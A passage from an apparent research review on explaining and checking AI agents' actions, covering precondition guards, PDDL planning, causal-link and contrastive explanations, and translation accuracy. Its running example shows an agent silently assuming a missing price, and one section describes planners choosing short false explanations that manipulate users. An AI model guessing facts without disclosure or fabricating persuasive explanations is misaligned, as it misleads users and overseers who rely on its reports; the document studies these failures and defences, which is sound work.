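The findings on trust conflict. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, report nearly the reverse from an experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who verified answers through the agent's explanations reported lower trust and reliance than those who checked sources, although they found the process more seamless. These findings could both be true if people who distrust the AI check its sources, then regain trust when the sources confirm its answer. The differences in trust don't show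 which group judged better.

The method of Vineis and colleagues therefore depends heavily on readers opening the lines that the explanation cites. If they read only the prose, they may be in much the same position as the people who missed most of the errors.

### Support, correctness and motive

The model that extracts the evidence can make mistakes, but pointers to the log make false claims easy to expose. If the explanation states that the agent found the youth price, a reader can open the cited line, see "Assume $30", and know that the price was assumed. Pointers don't expose what the model overlooks, because there is no line to open. A missing requirement is the worst case, since the explanation then looks complete.

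Even a perfect extraction shows only what the record contains. Vineis and colleagues state that they don't assess whether the agent's answer is correct, so an outdated price copied from the aquarium's website could still be labelled Fully Grounded.

The labels also can't show why the agent acted. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from whatever influenced it. They note that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it. A result can also justify a decision that it didn't influence. If the ticket page gives a youth price of $25 and the agent uses that figure, an Externally Grounded label identifies a good reason for it, but the model might have produced it from memory.

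When the record doesn't show a motive, as with the choice of $30, an explanation properly limited to the evidence has to leave the question open. If the engineer asked the agent instead, it would probably give a fluent answer, even though the record doesn't support one.

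## Explanations based on checked preconditions

Labels such as Self Grounded come after the run, when the family has already read that the passes will save $140. A program can also check each action against a list of required conditions before the action takes effect. If a condition isn't met, the program blocks the action and reports which condition failed, so the user gets an explanation that doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself.

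### States, actions and valid plans

This approach comes from automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. An *action* has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, the facts it adds or removes. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, write this compactly. An action a is applicable in a state s if

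pre(a) ⊆ s

and the state after it is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) is what the action removes and add(a) is what it adds. Suppose a truck in Paris is carrying a package for London. Driving there requires the truck to be in Paris and a road to connect the cities. It removes the fact "truck in Paris" and adds "truck in London". Delivering the package in London isn't applicable until that second fact holds.

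A plan is *valid* if each action is applicable when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. If a package must be delivered in London, a plan to deliver it and then drive there is invalid, even though each step is sensible on its own.

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the types of object, their possible relationships and the available actions, and a task file gives the particular objects, the initial state and the goal (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). A program called VAL can then check any proposed plan and report the first step whose preconditions are not met.

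### The aquarium report as an action

Reporting the saving can be an action too. In PDDL, with every price as a precondition, it might look like this:

```
(:action report-saving
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (known adult-price)
                     (known youth-price)
                     (known toddler-price)
                     (known pass-price))
  :effect (reported saving))
```

The program adds a "known" fact only when a tool result contains the price in question. The ticket page supplies three of them and the site search supplies none, so when the agent tries to report, the unmet preconditions are

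pre(report-saving) \ s = {known youth-price}

The program blocks the report, and the family reads the message "No saving reported, because no tool result gives the youth price." The agent can't bypass the block by writing "The youth price is $30", because nothing the model writes can add a "known" fact.

Unlike reasoning text, this message is certain to give the real cause. The program blocked the report because the price was missing, and the report would have gone out if the price had been there. But the message doesn't explain the model's guess.

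The check also automates the best clue from the earlier made-up example of likelihood ratios. In that example, every price appeared in a tool result in 45 of 50 correct runs and 5 of 50 incorrect ones. A program enforcing the rule would let through 50 reports, 45 of them correct, but would also hold back five correct reports.

The facts an agent checks must concern the item it acts on. A program that only searched the tool results for "30" would find a match even if the ticket page listed $30 as the price of parking. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard in SafeActBench, a set of 656 test cases. An agent that refunds a duplicate charge must first establish that the specific charge is a duplicate and can be refunded. Reading $49.99 on one charge doesn't establish the amount of another, even if the amounts are the same, so a refund can be correct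 and still count as unsupported.

The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, met every requirement in 67.2% of the cases. It was right 97.7% of the time when it only had to judge whether a given action should go ahead, but succeeded 60.3% of the time when it had to gather the evidence and then take a single action. An agent that is good at judging proposed actions can evidently still act, or give up, before it has the evidence.

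The timing of the check also matters. *Prefix Executability* (2026) describes a checklist that rejects plans that use information before collecting it. The aquarium agent's plan would pass because it includes a step for finding the prices. Only a check during the run can detect that this step returned nothing.

### Rules written by people and rules written by the model

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for household robots, tested in a simulated home. A language model splits a task into sub-goals and writes the actions for each one. About 250 lines of ordinary code then check the actions in order, tracking where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding and which containers are open. For example, the robot must open the fridge before putting a potato in it. At the first violation, the code returns a reason from a fixed list, such as "no find before pick",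 and the model rewrites that part of the plan.

Across four models and 38 tasks, the code blocked 206 actions. For a planner with no other safeguards, the share of steps the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. This is fair evidence because the simulator applies its own rules, not SAGE's. For planners that already had more structure, the gains were smaller and not significant.

*ConceptAgent* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2024), an earlier robot planner, has the language model itself write each tool's preconditions in PDDL. The model works from the tool's name and description and a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether an object is open or whether the robot is holding something. Whenever the model later chooses that tool, a program compares the preconditions with the robot's current picture of its surroundings. If any fail, the program cancels the action and sends the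 model a list of the failed ones.

A human expert had written 42 preconditions for ten tools. The model wrote 38, of which 37 matched the expert's. Whether the checks help the robot do its work is less certain. With Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, the agent completed 2 of 40 tasks without the checks and 5 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. When the agent also used tree search, a method that explores several possible continuations before choosing one, it completed 10 tasks with the checks and 2 without them.

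| | SAGE | ConceptAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the conditions | People | The language model |
| How the program knows the state | Expected effects of earlier actions | The robot's perception |
| Coverage | A fixed list of household actions | 37 matches to an expert's 42 conditions |
| Cost | 0.008 milliseconds to check a plan | Model calls to write the conditions |

SAGE's check is the more independent of the two. A model that writes its own conditions may not know that a cupboard must be open before anyone can search it, so it may leave out that condition and then try to search a closed cupboard. Still, ConceptAgent's model writes the conditions from a description of the tool rather than to defend an action it has already picked, so it has little opportunity to tailor them.

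A missing condition may leave the agent no worse off than having no checks, as Rivera and colleagues argue, but a person who reads "all preconditions satisfied" will probably take the list to be complete. Hand-written rules can have gaps too. Bui and colleagues' rule for picking things up, as stated, requires only that the robot has found some object, not necessarily the one it is about to pick up.

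The overhead figure for SAGE covers only the check. The whole system uses about seven times as many tokens as asking a model once for a plan. People may not have to keep writing such rules by hand, since a program recovered 14 of SAGE's 16 rules for the simulated home from records of successful and failed actions.

### Coding, customer service and office work

This approach suits coding agents well because a program can inspect the files they work on. StateMirror, described in a 2026 paper by Shan, Huo and colleagues, reads each proposed action and identifies its preconditions. For example, if an agent proposes running a script that imports DVC from the dvc package, StateMirror checks whether the package contains DVC. If it doesn't, StateMirror returns a warning that DVC is missing.

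On 2,508 actions that experts had labelled, StateMirror caught 72.2% of the invalid ones, and 94.0% of its warnings were correct. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three language models doing the same job caught 53.5%, and 69.4% of its warnings were correct. It took almost 18 seconds.

A warning from StateMirror is much stronger evidence than a pass. It warned about 72.2% of the invalid actions and 5.8% of the valid ones, a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favour of the action being invalid. It passed 94.2% of the valid actions and 27.8% of the invalid ones, a ratio of only 3.4 in favour of its being valid. The main reason is that StateMirror often failed to work out what an action took for granted, which accounts for 288 of its 390 misses. (All the actions came from failed runs and had already shown signs of trouble, so the ratios may differ in ordinary work.)

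How an agent expresses an action also affects whether a program can check it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested edits of the form "replace lines 40 to 52" on files that had shifted by one line. The edits silently damaged 99.1% of the files. When the software refused ambiguous matches, edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced either landed in the right place or failed in a way the agent could notice, even in files that had shifted or been reindented.

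In customer service, the conditions mostly concern permission. LeanGuard (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) checks every tool call against 45 rules for retail, airline and telecom agents. A language model drafted the rules from written company policies, and people corrected them. One rule requires the customer to have confirmed the exact exchange the agent is about to make. The program looks for that confirmation in its own records, so the agent can't meet the rule by stating that the customer agreed. When a call breaks a rule, the agent receives the rule's name and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

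Agents based on five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. They completed 70.9% of tasks with the guard and 72.7% without it, a difference that wasn't significant. The hints seem to have helped, because the share was 68.9% when refusals came without them.

For office tools, *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) proposes sending an email only after matching the recipient's name to a specific person. For web agents, *ContractSkill* (2026) attaches conditions to each step and checks them against the page's address, text and form fields. *ToolGate* (2026) also checks the results that tools return. In one example, a weather service returns the temperature in New York but no humidity, so the program rejects the result and tries another service. Similarly, requiring the aquarium site search to return a price would have revealed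 the problem one step before the agent guessed.

These systems send the failed condition to the agent, and their experiments mostly measure whether the agent recovers. Measuring recovery doesn't show whether seeing the same message helps people judge the agent's work. Users might see only the finished report, after the agent has fixed the problem without telling them.

### Plans that sound right and can't be carried out

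Checking preconditions would be of little use if agents reliably respected them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) measured how often they do. It gave models 50 tasks in plain English, such as moving patients between hospital wards or assigning web traffic to servers, and kept a PDDL version of each task hidden from them. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

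In 1,200 of the 1,800 runs, a model had to produce a whole plan or declare the task impossible. In the other 600, it worked as an agent, with some tools for inspecting the situation and others for changing it. An action with an unmet precondition ended the run.

GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, achieved the best result for whole plans, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%). The best result for agents was 16 of 40 (40%). Models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those successes came from a single task.

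It is odd that agents did worse than plans written in advance, because an agent could have looked up the task, planned everything and then carried out the plan. Agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and precondition violations ended about two-thirds of their runs on solvable tasks. Runs ended at the first violation, which is a harsh rule, and the researchers acknowledge that a more forgiving one would favour agents.

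Nobody rated how persuasive the models' reasoning was, but the results still bear on what it is worth as evidence. With the step-by-step prompt, every plan followed a stretch of written reasoning, yet averaged over the four models only 47.5% of those plans solved the task. The prompt appeared to help GPT-4o and to hurt Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose share of executable plans dropped from 45% to 27.5%. (None of the differences between prompts survives a correction for the number of comparisons.)

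In another test, a second call to the same model acted as a critic that read the run so far and could reject a proposed action. Violations ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% without it. The critic let most of the invalid actions through, whereas the hidden PDDL model caught all of them.

The four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, were all old by late 2026. The researchers deliberately chose models without training in long reasoning. Newer models plan far better. Corrêa and colleagues gave models 360 much harder problems directly in PDDL. Some of these problems need over a thousand steps. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234.

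Gemini 3.1 Pro still produced no valid plan for 115 problems, and the researchers relied on VAL to tell which plans were valid. Deciding when not to act also remains difficult. In the SafeActBench cases where the right course was to investigate and then do nothing, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 63.4% of the time and the best model, Qwen3.8-Flash, 72.6%.

### Writing the conditions

Someone has to decide what the conditions are, and the aquarium rule shows how easily a reasonable one can go wrong. If y is the youth price, the saving over four visits is

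(2 × 40 + y) × 4 − 300 = 20 + 4y

So even if the five-year-old got in free, the passes would save $20. An agent that never found the youth price could still truthfully tell the family that the passes are worth buying, but the rule would block that report as well as the guess. A developer could add a second action for reporting a minimum, or an estimate with its assumptions listed, but would have to think of this beforehand.

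Many requirements can be handled this way. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the security and safety requirements in three sets of agent tests and found that programs could enforce 93 of the 126 (74%). The share ranged from 17 of 18 in one set to 34 of 57 in a medical one.

Having models write the conditions saves work but brings back the risk of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, reports that between 24.8% and 34.2% of models' translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning on one benchmark. ConceptAgent's model did much better, probably because it only had to combine properties from a list. A mistranslated rule is a particular problem for a reader because the program enforces it exactly and reports that the check passed.

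### Reading the facts

A check can only be as reliable as the program's information about the world. LeanGuard reads a company's own database and StateMirror reads the actual files, which are about as reliable as such sources get. Websites are harder to use because text such as "Adults $40. Under 3 free." first has to be split into separate facts. A simple program will miss the youth price if the page lists it as "child admission". A language model would probably recognise it, but the check would then depend on the model interpreting the page correctly.

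In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), a model that can read images is given the screen and answers yes or no to whether an action should run now. The software blocks the action if the probability of "no" is high enough. This may well be a useful filter, but it relies on the model's unverified answer.

Albinhassan and colleagues use software that prevents the model from writing an action whose preconditions don't hold, and their agents complete more than 90% of tasks in two simulated households. But they note that a plan is certain to work only if the rules describe the world correctly and the agent has identified the objects correctly. Most of the remaining failures came from misidentified objects. Similarly, a real robot tested by Rivera and colleagues completed only 6 of 30 tasks, although its plans were highly accurate. It often failed to locate an object or to put it down in the right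 place.

When the precondition is that the user has confirmed an action, a program can verify that somebody clicked "approve", but not that they understood what they were approving. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, and each of those approvals would have met the precondition.

### Possible, allowed and wise

A satisfied precondition shows that an action was possible or that the rules allowed it, but not that it was a good idea. Althoubi makes the same point about checks on commands and edits, which show whether an action can be carried out as written, but not whether the intended change is correct. If the aquarium agent had found all four prices and then multiplied by five visits, the report would have passed.

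In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) used software that refused any change to a customer's bank account until the agent had verified the customer's identity. None of the agent's 467 changes broke this rule, but the agent completed only 49% of its tasks correctly, about the same as without the rule. A customer could learn from the identity checks that the agent had followed procedure, but very little about whether it had made the right changes.

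Blocking bad actions one at a time may not make the whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the reviewers rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low.

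These problems grow as tasks become more open-ended. Nobody can list in advance everything that must be true before an agent may call a source trustworthy or a summary fair. Developers can still check parts of such a task, such as whether the agent opened every document it cites, or they can forbid whatever they can't specify. In another set of tests by Sankar and colleagues, LeanGuard takes the second approach and blocks general shell commands because it can't determine their effects. This is safe, but it rules out much of what people want agents for.

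Preconditions also can't explain why an agent chose one permitted action over another, because many actions pass the check at any moment. The aquarium agent could search the site for a youth price because the site was available, but it could have searched for the opening hours for the same reason. The price search differed because it was a step in the agent's plan to work out the saving.

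## Symbolic plans as explanations of purpose

A planner is a program that takes a formal description of the available actions, the starting state and the goal, usually in PDDL, and searches for a valid plan. The structure of the resulting symbolic plan shows what each action is for, which a precondition check does not.

### Causal links

Suppose the aquarium's ticket page gives every day price, including the youth price, but the pass prices are on a separate membership page. A planner could produce this plan:

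| Step | Action | Needs | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the ticket page | Nothing | Day prices known |
| 2 | Open the membership page | Nothing | Pass price known |
| 3 | Calculate the saving | Day prices known, pass price known | Saving known |
| 4 | Report the saving | Saving known | Saving reported (the goal) |

*Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines a *causal link* as a triple

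⟨a_p, f, a_c⟩

in which action a_p, the producer, makes true a fact f that action a_c, the consumer, needs as a precondition. In the paper's own example, a robot moves to a location because it has to be there to prepare an object. Step 2 of the aquarium plan has the link

⟨open the membership page, pass price known, calculate the saving⟩

A second link runs from the calculation to the report, which achieves the goal. If the family asks, "Why did you open the membership page?", a program can follow this chain and answer, "To learn the pass price, so that I could calculate the saving you asked me to report."

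*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes such a chain as one of the best-known ways to explain why an action is in a plan. If the plan also contained a search for the opening hours, no chain would lead from that search to the goal, and the program would have to answer that the search had no purpose. A language model asked the same question could easily make up a purpose.

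Chains are most useful when an action and its purpose are far apart. *Explainable Planning* (2017) gives the example of a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon so that the network can meet the evening peak in demand without overheating. Someone reading the plan in order might well take the afternoon step for a mistake.

### What would go wrong under the user's alternative

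People who ask "why A?" often mean "why A rather than B?", and the answer depends on B. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

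Their method turns the user's alternative into a constraint, adds it to the formal model, has the planner solve the restricted problem, and shows the user both plans. Suppose the family asks why the agent opened the membership page rather than skipping it. The constraint is that the plan must not include opening that page. If opening a page takes one minute in the model and phoning the aquarium takes ten, the new plan opens the ticket page and phones for the pass price. That takes 11 minutes instead of 2, so the answer is that skipping the membership page would add nine minutes. If the model contained no phone, the planner would find no plan, and the answer would be that the family can't get the saving without that page.

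Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected the 168 questions they asked. They classed 151 of them (89.9%) as contrastive. The most common form, with 75 questions, was "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?" The researchers added the "rather than not" themselves, so the 89.9% is a little high. Some of the people who asked these questions may only have wanted the causal chain.

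A user can respond to the new plan with another constraint, and may end up convinced that their own plan is better than any the planner offers. But they can only propose alternatives that the model can express. If the family has a cousin who works at the aquarium and knows all the prices, but the model has no action for asking a cousin, the planner can't include that step in a plan.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

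Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the user is mistaken about the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as correcting that mistake. They assume two formal models, the planner's own and the user's, which may differ about the starting state, the goal, or what actions need and do. The planner's plan π is the cheapest in its own model but not in the user's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model, each of which brings it into line with the planner's on one point. The explanation is *complete* if, in the corrected model M̂,

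C(π, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

where C(π, M̂) is the cost of the plan and C\*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal. The *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this.

If the family believes the ticket page also lists pass prices, then in their model three steps are enough and opening the membership page is a detour. Telling them that the ticket page doesn't list pass prices is enough to explain the four-step plan, because no shorter plan works in the corrected model. The family may also be wrong about the opening hours, but the explanation leaves that out because it doesn't affect the plan.

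The paper's example shows that choosing the correction takes some care. A Fetch robot has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over, and tucking the arm also makes it crouch. Its plan is therefore to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A person who knows none of this sees no need for the tuck. Their model differs from the robot's on three points, but telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough. Telling them only that moving requires a crouch would make them think the plan couldn't work, because they don't know that tucking makes the robot crouch.

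The same thing can happen after a successful explanation. If the person accepts the correction about the arm and later learns, correctly, that the robot must also crouch, the plan will look broken again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further true correction can undo it. Minimally complete explanations, the shortest ones that satisfy the person, don't have this property.

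This approach requires a formal model of what the user believes. The 2017 paper assumes that such a model is available and that the user can plan as well as the planner can. Both assumptions are unrealistic for a family using its phone. However, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, reports user studies in which people understood such explanations and thought them necessary. There may be several smallest sets of corrections, and according to the 2020 survey, users value some of them more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

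Sometimes the user knows better than the agent. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account in which the user can correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. A parent who knows that the membership page is out of date could then fix the plan as well as understand it.

### False explanations that work

The designer chooses whether to require that every correction agree with the planner's own model. Nothing else in the method depends on this requirement. If the designer drops it, the same search will look for whatever statement makes the plan seem best to the user, whether or not that statement is true.

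*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a scenario in which a false explanation is tempting. After an earthquake, a rescuer takes a roundabout route through a building, and a teammate with an old map asks why. Rubble blocks the direct route in several places, and the true explanation must list all of them. The rescuer could instead falsely say that one door is blocked, which is shorter and accounts for the route equally well. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, devote part of a chapter to such lies and warn that an agent able to model people's beliefs can also manipulate them.

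The preference for short explanations therefore favours a lie whenever the lie is shorter than the truth. A user can't detect the lie by asking whether the explanation makes sense of the plan, because the method selects false explanations that do, so they would have to check the door. Even the honest version omits every difference that doesn't affect the plan's cost, and the user might have cared about some of those.

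### Faithful to the model

Explanations drawn from a plan are faithful by construction in the sense that they come from the same formal model that the planner used to choose the actions. The intervention test, which is hard to interpret for reasoning text, is simple here. If an engineer deletes "pass price known" from the calculation's requirements, a planner that looks for the shortest plan will no longer open the membership page. The stated purpose therefore affects what the planner does, as Davidson's account of acting for a reason requires.

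This holds less well for planners that stop at the first plan they find, since that plan may contain useless steps. The explanation also leaves out how the planner searched. If two pages list the pass price and each takes a minute to open, the causal chain explains why the agent opened a page that lists the price, but not why it chose that page over the other. The correct answer to a contrastive question would be that the other page would have done just as well.

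If the formal model is wrong about the world, the explanation can correctly state why the planner chose an action but be wrong about what the action will achieve. For example, if the aquarium has moved its pass prices to a third page, the planner still chose the membership page to learn the pass price, but it won't find the price there.

The explanation may also fail to match what happened when a language model carries out the plan, because the model may skip steps, as coding agents often do. The causal links then explain only the plan, and the family needs the log to check whether the model followed it. Software that carries out only the planner's actions avoids this problem. The remaining weak points are the translations from the user's words into the formal model and from the formal explanation back into words.

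### Translating the task into a formal model

In their 2026 review, Dantas and colleagues cite a range of 24.8% to 34.2% for correct translations into PDDL. The range comes from a benchmark in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training and, according to Dantas and colleagues, the best model with such training scored 34.2%. The tasks come from three toy domains, including stacking blocks and carrying balls between rooms. The model receives an English description and must write the starting state and the goal, while the rules for actions are already fixed.

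One task can have many correct translations, so Zuo and colleagues wrote a program to recognise them. It turns each translation into a graph of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies but doesn't state, and tests whether renaming the objects would make the graph identical to that of a reference version.

Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% could be solved by a planner, but only 24.8% represented the task correctly. If all the correct translations were solvable, then about 93% of the wrong ones were too (69.6 ÷ 75.2). The planner was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to find a plan for a correct translation as for a wrong one (1 ÷ 0.93). Most of the plans solved a different task from the one given, and a valid plan with an unbroken causal chain was almost no evidence that GPT-4o had understood the task.

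Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran models on about 60 Planetarium problems at a time and let them revise a rejected translation twice. GPT-5.5 got the meaning right in 93% to 98% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in all of them. On harder tasks involving time and quantities, these two models reproduced the reference version only 7% to 25% of the time. A translation passed only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from the names of objects, so some of the failures may be good translations, though it's hard to tell how many.

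Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used messier language but had the language models translate only the goal. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals, mostly for testing video games, and more than half the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the formal model, and the correct response to those was to say so. Six models from 2025 responded correctly 92% to 96% of the time.

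The models' most worrying error was translating inexpressible goals, which each model did for two to four goals out of 45. In these cases, the user receives a valid plan for a goal they didn't ask for, with an accurate explanation of how each step serves that goal.

In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had an agent write everything, including what each action requires and does. They then ran the resulting plans in simulators the agent had never had access to.

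| Study | What the model wrote | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Starting state and goal | Same meaning as the reference | GPT-4o 24.8% |
| Rosa and colleagues | Starting state and goal | Same meaning as the reference | GPT-4.1-mini 27–42%, GPT-5.5 93–98%, Opus 4.7 100% |
| Rosa and colleagues | The same, with time or quantities | Exact match apart from names | GPT-4.1-mini 0–7%, GPT-5.5 7–13%, Opus 4.7 22–25% |
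| Balyo and colleagues | Goal only | Match with a reference or an expert's approval, or a correct refusal | 92–96% |
| Laule and colleagues | Actions, starting state and goal | Plan works in a simulator | 89.6% |

Laule and colleagues' method succeeded on 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3% for earlier translation methods and 74.5% for language models that planned directly. That is probably the most relevant figure in the table for someone who wants the task done. It is weaker evidence for someone who wants an explanation, because a plan can work even if the model behind it is wrong. If the agent had mistakenly written that the ticket page opens only after the membership page, the first two steps of the aquarium plan would be swapped and the plan would still succeed. But the explanation would wrongly give the membership page a second purpose, unlocking the ticket page. Laule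 and colleagues don't claim that the agent's formal models match the real rules.

A second language model isn't a reliable check on the translation. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 translations that such a model had judged. Nine of the 12 it accepted were faithful to the description, but so were eight of the 12 it rejected.

### Translating the explanation back

The chain "open the membership page, pass price known, calculate the saving" is readable enough, but explanations of real plans get long. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite formal accounts of how a robot's plans compared. The new versions were shorter and clearer, and they kept their meaning according to an automatic measure. But such measures compare texts as a whole, so a swapped name or a missing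 "not" may barely change the score. An error of that kind would make the explanation unfaithful even if the formal account was faithful, and the user would have no way of noticing.

### What people do with plans and their explanations

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a formal planner with GPT-4o. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms, two plans from each of four sources. By design, all the formal planner's plans were correct and half of GPT-4o's were wrong.

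| Source of the plans | Correct verdicts, out of 2 | Trust before feedback (1 to 7) | Trust after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal planner | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 1.76 | No significant difference from GPT-4o | No significant difference from GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o with a chance to revise | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that trust depends mainly on correctness, and the trust ratings support this. They also conclude that explanations made people better at judging plans, but the study's design can't establish this. People in the explanation group gave their verdicts after reading an explanation that stated whether the plan was correct, while verdicts on the plain GPT-4o plans were given before any feedback. Surprisingly, people who had just read the answer still got 12% of the verdicts wrong.

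The comparison between the two planners has a similar problem, since someone who accepted every plan would score 2 out of 2 with the formal planner and 1 out of 2 with GPT-4o. The formal planner also gave no reasons for its plans, so the study measures how people respond to correct plans rather than to causal links or contrasts.

A larger study did test explanations that a program computed from a formal model. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a parent's afternoon. Nineteen activities were worth different numbers of points, but there wasn't time for all of them. The program worked out the conflicts, which are sets of activities that don't all fit into the afternoon but would if any one of them were dropped. In a simplified example, the parent can take the children to their match or cook dinner, but not both. If the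 parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is that they would have to skip the match.

One group of 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and received answers built from templates. The other group of 66 could ask in their own words or pick a suggested question, and language models translated the questions and the answers. Both groups relied on the same underlying computation and had 15 minutes.

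The conversational group scored an average of 20.8 points out of a possible 27, not significantly different from the template group's 20.5. Ten people in the first group and nine in the second found the best possible afternoon. Yet the conversational group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. In the studies of reasoning text, too, people liked a format better without doing better with it.

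In the conversational group, people who asked more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such relation. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations helped those who used them. Keener participants may also have both asked more questions and tried harder, although that should have produced some of the same effect in the template group.

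The models translated questions fairly well, correctly classifying 91 of the 100 that the researchers checked. Most of the errors led only to a needless request for clarification. The researchers did not measure whether the translated answers were correct. They also switched off the component that lets users state new goals in their own words, so the study did not test the riskiest translation.

Neither experiment asked people to use a plan's explanations to tell sound behaviour from unsound. Fouilhé and colleagues come closest, but they left out a group without explanations because an earlier study had already found that explaining conflicts helped people choose between goals. That is a different skill from noticing that an agent has made up a price.

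### Checkable purposes and general agents

Game testing is close to ideal for this approach. According to Balyo and colleagues, an expert describes a game's rules once and can reuse the description for hundreds of tests. Software reads the starting state directly from the game, so a language model has to translate only the goal. Warehouses and power networks are similar in that the actions are few and known, and the same planning model can be reused many times.

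By contrast, a family asks the aquarium question only once, so nobody will pay an expert to describe the task. An agent like Laule and colleagues' could write the description, but the purposes would then be only as reliable as a description that no person has checked. Standard planners also assume that the world is fully known and that actions always have their stated effects. A search that may or may not find a youth price breaks those assumptions, and the planner has to start again from whatever the search returned.

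Suppose, though, that a planner had produced the original mistake. The search for the youth price fails, and the formal model includes an action called "assume a price". The causal chain shows that the purpose of the assumption is to supply a youth price for the calculation. If the engineer asks why the agent assumed $30 rather than $25, the planner finds an equally short plan with $25, so nothing in the model favoured $30. If the engineer asks why the agent didn't tell the family, the planner finds that telling them adds a step the goal doesn't require. The fix is to make disclosure part of the goal.

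Those answers are better than anything in the language model's record of the same mistake, and the engineer can test each one by changing the formal model and running the planner again. But they depend on the planner having chosen the number. In a more realistic system, the planner would call for an assumption about the price and a language model would fill in the figure. The engineer would then know for certain why the agent needed a guess, but would have only the language model's explanation for why it guessed $30.
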